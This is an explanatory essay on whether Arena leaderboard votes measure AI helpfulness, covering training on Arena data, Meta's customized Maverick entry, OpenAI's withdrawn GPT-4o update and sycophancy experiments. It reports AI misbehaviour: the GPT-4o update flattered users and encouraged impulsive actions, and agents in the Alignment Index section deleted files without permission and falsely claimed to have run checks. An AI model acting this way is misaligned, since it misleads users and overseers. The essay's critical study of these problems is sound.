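On 22 November 2026, different models led Arena's text board and its *Coding Index* (2026), the coding part of its agent board. The Coding Index drew on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models. The words in brackets after each model's name show how much effort the model puts into reasoning.

| Model | Rank by text votes | Rank on the Coding Index | Rank on task completion in coding |
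|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 | below 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 | 4 (preliminary) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | below 15 | 8 | 5 |

No OpenAI model was in the top 15 on the text board, but six versions of OpenAI's models were in the top 15 on the Coding Index. Someone choosing a coding agent from the text board's top 15 would have missed all six.

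On the text board, Carbon led Fable 5.2 by only 25 points, an expected win rate of about 54%. On the Coding Index, Fable 5.2 was 107 points ahead of second place and 196 ahead of Carbon. The Coding Index uses a different scale that isn't based on battles, so the formula doesn't convert those gaps into win rates. Still, Fable 5.2's lead over second place is larger than the gap between second and seventh.

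The comparison can't show that chat voters prefer models that are worse at getting work done, because the text board covers every kind of chat and the Coding Index covers only coding. A change of topic alone can reorder models, as it did in Arena's own votes. The two boards may also attract different people, and they count different things. Isolating the effect of the measure would require votes and test results on the same finished pieces of work.

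Even within the Coding Index, where the kind of work is held constant, Fable 5.2's standing depends on the signal. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) came first with 1,346 points, Fable 5.2 second with 1,338 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) third with 1,334. Most of Fable 5.2's 107-point lead over Opus 5.5 must come from the other three signals: praise, steerability and clean use of the command line. A developer who cares only about getting the task done would see little difference between these three models.

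Cost and time might determine that developer's choice, but the score includes neither. The median coding task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Fable 5.2, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes with Carbon.

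## What happened when models were tuned to win approval

Finished models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show what pursuing votes does to a model. An experiment can start from one model and change only how much of its training data comes from Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) did this with a small language model in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them work at Cohere, a company that has entered its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of those models less often than competitors' models.

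### Training on Arena's own data

Singh and colleagues took a base model with 7 billion parameters and gave it the same final training three times, changing only the mix of examples. Each run used about 166,000 examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, maths, code and work in several languages.

Each version then answered 500 English prompts from ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts that Arena's operators chose from real users' prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The three versions also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The third column below shows the win rates converted with Arena's formula.

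| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap in Arena points | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

With 70% Arena data, the model gained the equivalent of about 200 points on Arena's kind of prompt, and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, hardly changed. The gain is far too large to be chance, since 500 prompts give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 0.6-point difference between the first and last rows could be chance. The 2.1-point drop at 30% Arena data probably isn't, but the drop didn't grow at 70%.

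The contrast shows how much a win rate depends on which prompts it is measured on. A company can greatly raise a model's win rate by training it on examples like the ones it will receive on Arena, without increasing its knowledge. The 200 points are therefore not a sign of greater knowledge.

Singh and colleagues go further and conclude that the gains don't carry over to other work. MMLU is a weak test of that because it mostly tests factual knowledge, which a short final round of training rarely changes, whatever the examples. Each Arena example also replaced one about instructions, maths, code or languages, so tests of those skills would be better for detecting any decline.

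The size of the gain with human voters is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge because ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general, and a model that has just been trained on Arena battles may gain more with an AI judge than with people. OpenAI's models supplied many of the answers in those battles, and GPT-4o may give higher ratings to answers that resemble them.

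Arena's prompts are also partly predictable. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January. Arena now limits how many battles on the same prompt count towards the score. This makes past prompts less useful for tuning a model, but they still help because a model can also learn from them what kinds of things people ask.

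Companies did not have equal access to this preview. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. They think companies probably use the data to improve their scores, but the experiment shows only that companies could.

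### Publishing the best of many variants

A company can also raise its score by choosing among models it has already trained. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names, and in early 2025 they could release the one that did best and keep the other scores private. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main board between January and March of that year.

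A measured score is the true score plus or minus some luck in which votes came in, so the highest of many measured scores is probably too high. If 27 identical variants each receive 3,000 votes, the standard error of each score is about 6 points, and the highest score will be about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck could easily produce a 17-point gap.

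Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice and found larger gains, reporting about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Their simulated variants differed in true quality, and LMArena replied that picking a better model is not a bias. It added that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases.

LMArena is right that choosing the variant people like best doesn't make its win rate false. Only luck in the votes makes it false, and votes that arrive after release dilute that luck. If the lucky 3,000 votes become a quarter of the total, the 13 extra points shrink to about 3. But the published score still belongs to a model that was selected for its appeal to voters. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that Cohere considered about equally good, each slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097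 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, but if the gap is real, a company that follows the votes will pick the higher-scoring version even though the company's other tests don't favour it.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model, in April 2025 and announced an Arena score of 1,417, which put it second on the text board. But the model on Arena was an experimental version that the public could not download, and a note on Meta's own chart said it was "optimized for conversationality". Singh and colleagues point out that Arena did not guarantee that a model on its board was the one the public could use.

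LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers tended to be long, chatty and enthusiastic, with many emoji, while the released version's were shorter and plainer. LMArena then added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked around 32nd, behind models that were many months old.

The experimental version ranked fifth with style control on, so correcting for length and formatting removed only three of the roughly 30 places between the two versions. Style control didn't cover emoji or an enthusiastic tone, which may explain some of the rest. The experimental version may also have given better answers. We can't separate these explanations from the votes, because Meta changed everything at once.

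LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to win human preference. It also said it was changing its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. It published its analysis of emoji and tone the same month. The score of 1,417 did measure how voters responded to the experimental version, but it was a mistake to use it as evidence about a different model with the same name.

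### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave the model fresher data.

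Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it didn't report an experiment that changed only the thumbs signal.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But none of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process.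 The company weighed a few testers' doubts against the users' approval and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI linked to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. On Sunday night the company changed the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

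Side-by-side comparisons by ChatGPT users are similar to Arena battles, so this case is directly relevant to what votes measure. Users tended to prefer a model that OpenAI decided was bad for them. However, OpenAI gave no figures for how strongly they preferred the update and didn't say whether they changed their minds as they kept using it.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A vote on Arena is also short-term feedback, usually given after a single prompt. Flattery can please a user at first but become tiresome over repeated conversations, or cause harm outside the chat.

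OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests look good. Users' preference is therefore one of several kinds of evidence, and the others can outweigh it.

### Flattery that leaves people worse off

The GPT-4o case does not show whether the flattery harmed the people who liked it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared how 11 AI models and people answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

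Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked with the sycophantic one were more convinced afterward that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

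This is the most direct evidence against reading votes as a measure of helpfulness in the alignment sense, because people gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less inclined to make peace. The experiments measured what people intended to do, though, not whether they later apologised or lost a friend. Some participants may also have been right about their conflict and lost nothing by standing firm, but a sycophantic chatbot endorses people whether they are right or wrong.

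Arena voters can compare two answers. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), tested whether having a choice helps. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their political views to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk with the validating ones. Short conversations with these chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as highly biased.

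A political argument is a hard test because people rarely enjoy having their convictions challenged. Most Arena prompts don't involve anyone's convictions, which may be why Prolific found only a modest reward for sycophancy in HUMAINE. The reward is probably larger for personal advice, where the experiments found that flattery does harm.

### Refusals

Voters also dislike being refused. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed almost 50,000 pairs of Arena answers. He trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those where the model lacked the information or ability to help. Users chose ethical refusals about a quarter as often as ordinary answers. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was longer and addressed what the user had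 asked.

So voters distinguish between refusals to some extent. But the voter is also the person who was refused, and nobody votes on behalf of the people an answer might harm. We can't tell from a low win rate whether the model was too cautious or was right to refuse.

Even rare refusals can lower a model's ranking. Suppose a model refuses 2% of prompts and wins 12% of those battles, when it would have won 50% of them by answering. Its overall win rate falls from 50% to 49.2%, which lowers its Arena score by about 5 points, enough to lose a few places near the top of the text board. A company that wants to climb the board therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less, whether or not the refusals protect anyone.

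### The Arena Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that measures some of what votes leave out. The Arena Alignment Index compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents worked on users' tasks. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the index's three signals as unauthorized actions (doing something the user didn't ask for), false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and deceptive completion (claiming to have finished work that is incomplete).

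Arena named OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that scores had improved across generations. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely reported having run checks. If Arena spread the sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. A model that deleted files in 1% of them would have a true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%, so the index can identify models that often misbehave but would be unreliable for ranking the careful ones.

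The models that lead the preliminary index only partly match those that lead in preference. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report on Arena's latest funding, listed several OpenAI models near the top of the index, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Six weeks later, the Claude models held similar places on the text board, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15.

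The index covers agents at work rather than chat, so Arena's overall agent scores, which rely mainly on users' reactions, are a closer comparison. In one set of these scores, Opus 5.5 had +20.35%, GPT-6 Astra +15.15% and GPT-6.1 Sol +13.72%. Sol, one of the best-behaved agents, therefore did well on both measures, but users responded better to the other two. Arena put the median cost of a task at $0.75 with Sol and $6.17 with Opus 5.5.

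The index covers only part of helpfulness in the alignment sense. An agent can praise a hopeless business plan without taking an unauthorized action, citing a false source or falsely claiming to have finished a task. In Cheng's experiments, answers that gave this kind of praise caused the harm.

### When tuning also improves the answers

Training a model to please people sometimes makes it better. People vote against answers that ignore their instructions or contain mistakes they can see, so a model trained on votes can learn to avoid both. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. When a request is purely a matter of taste, a model that wins more votes has improved. Arena used 5 million votes and explicit scoring criteria to train image generators, and one of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard.

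A model can also win more votes without being trained on them. In November 2026, Arena described training a model whose only reward came from AI agents trying out the apps it built. The model gained 50 Arena points, which suggests that voters notice when an app works better, at least when they can try it themselves. On a leaderboard, this gain looks the same as a 50-point gain from emoji, though the two are very different for someone who needs the app.

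A ranking may be more informative before companies start tuning their models for it. Singh and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. When nobody is tuning for votes, a model that wins more of them has probably improved in general, because better training improves accuracy, clarity and obedience to instructions together. Companies that tune for votes can raise the score by changing only what voters notice most easily.

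Older rankings cover only older models, and a board's scores don't show which models their makers tuned for it. Meta's two Mavericks suggest a better comparison, in which a company enters a model before and after tuning it on user feedback and gives both versions the same tests of correctness and task completion. If the tuned version gained 50 points and also finished more tasks, the votes would have tracked a real improvement. If it finished no more tasks, users might still enjoy its answers more, but the higher score would be no reason to trust it with harder work.
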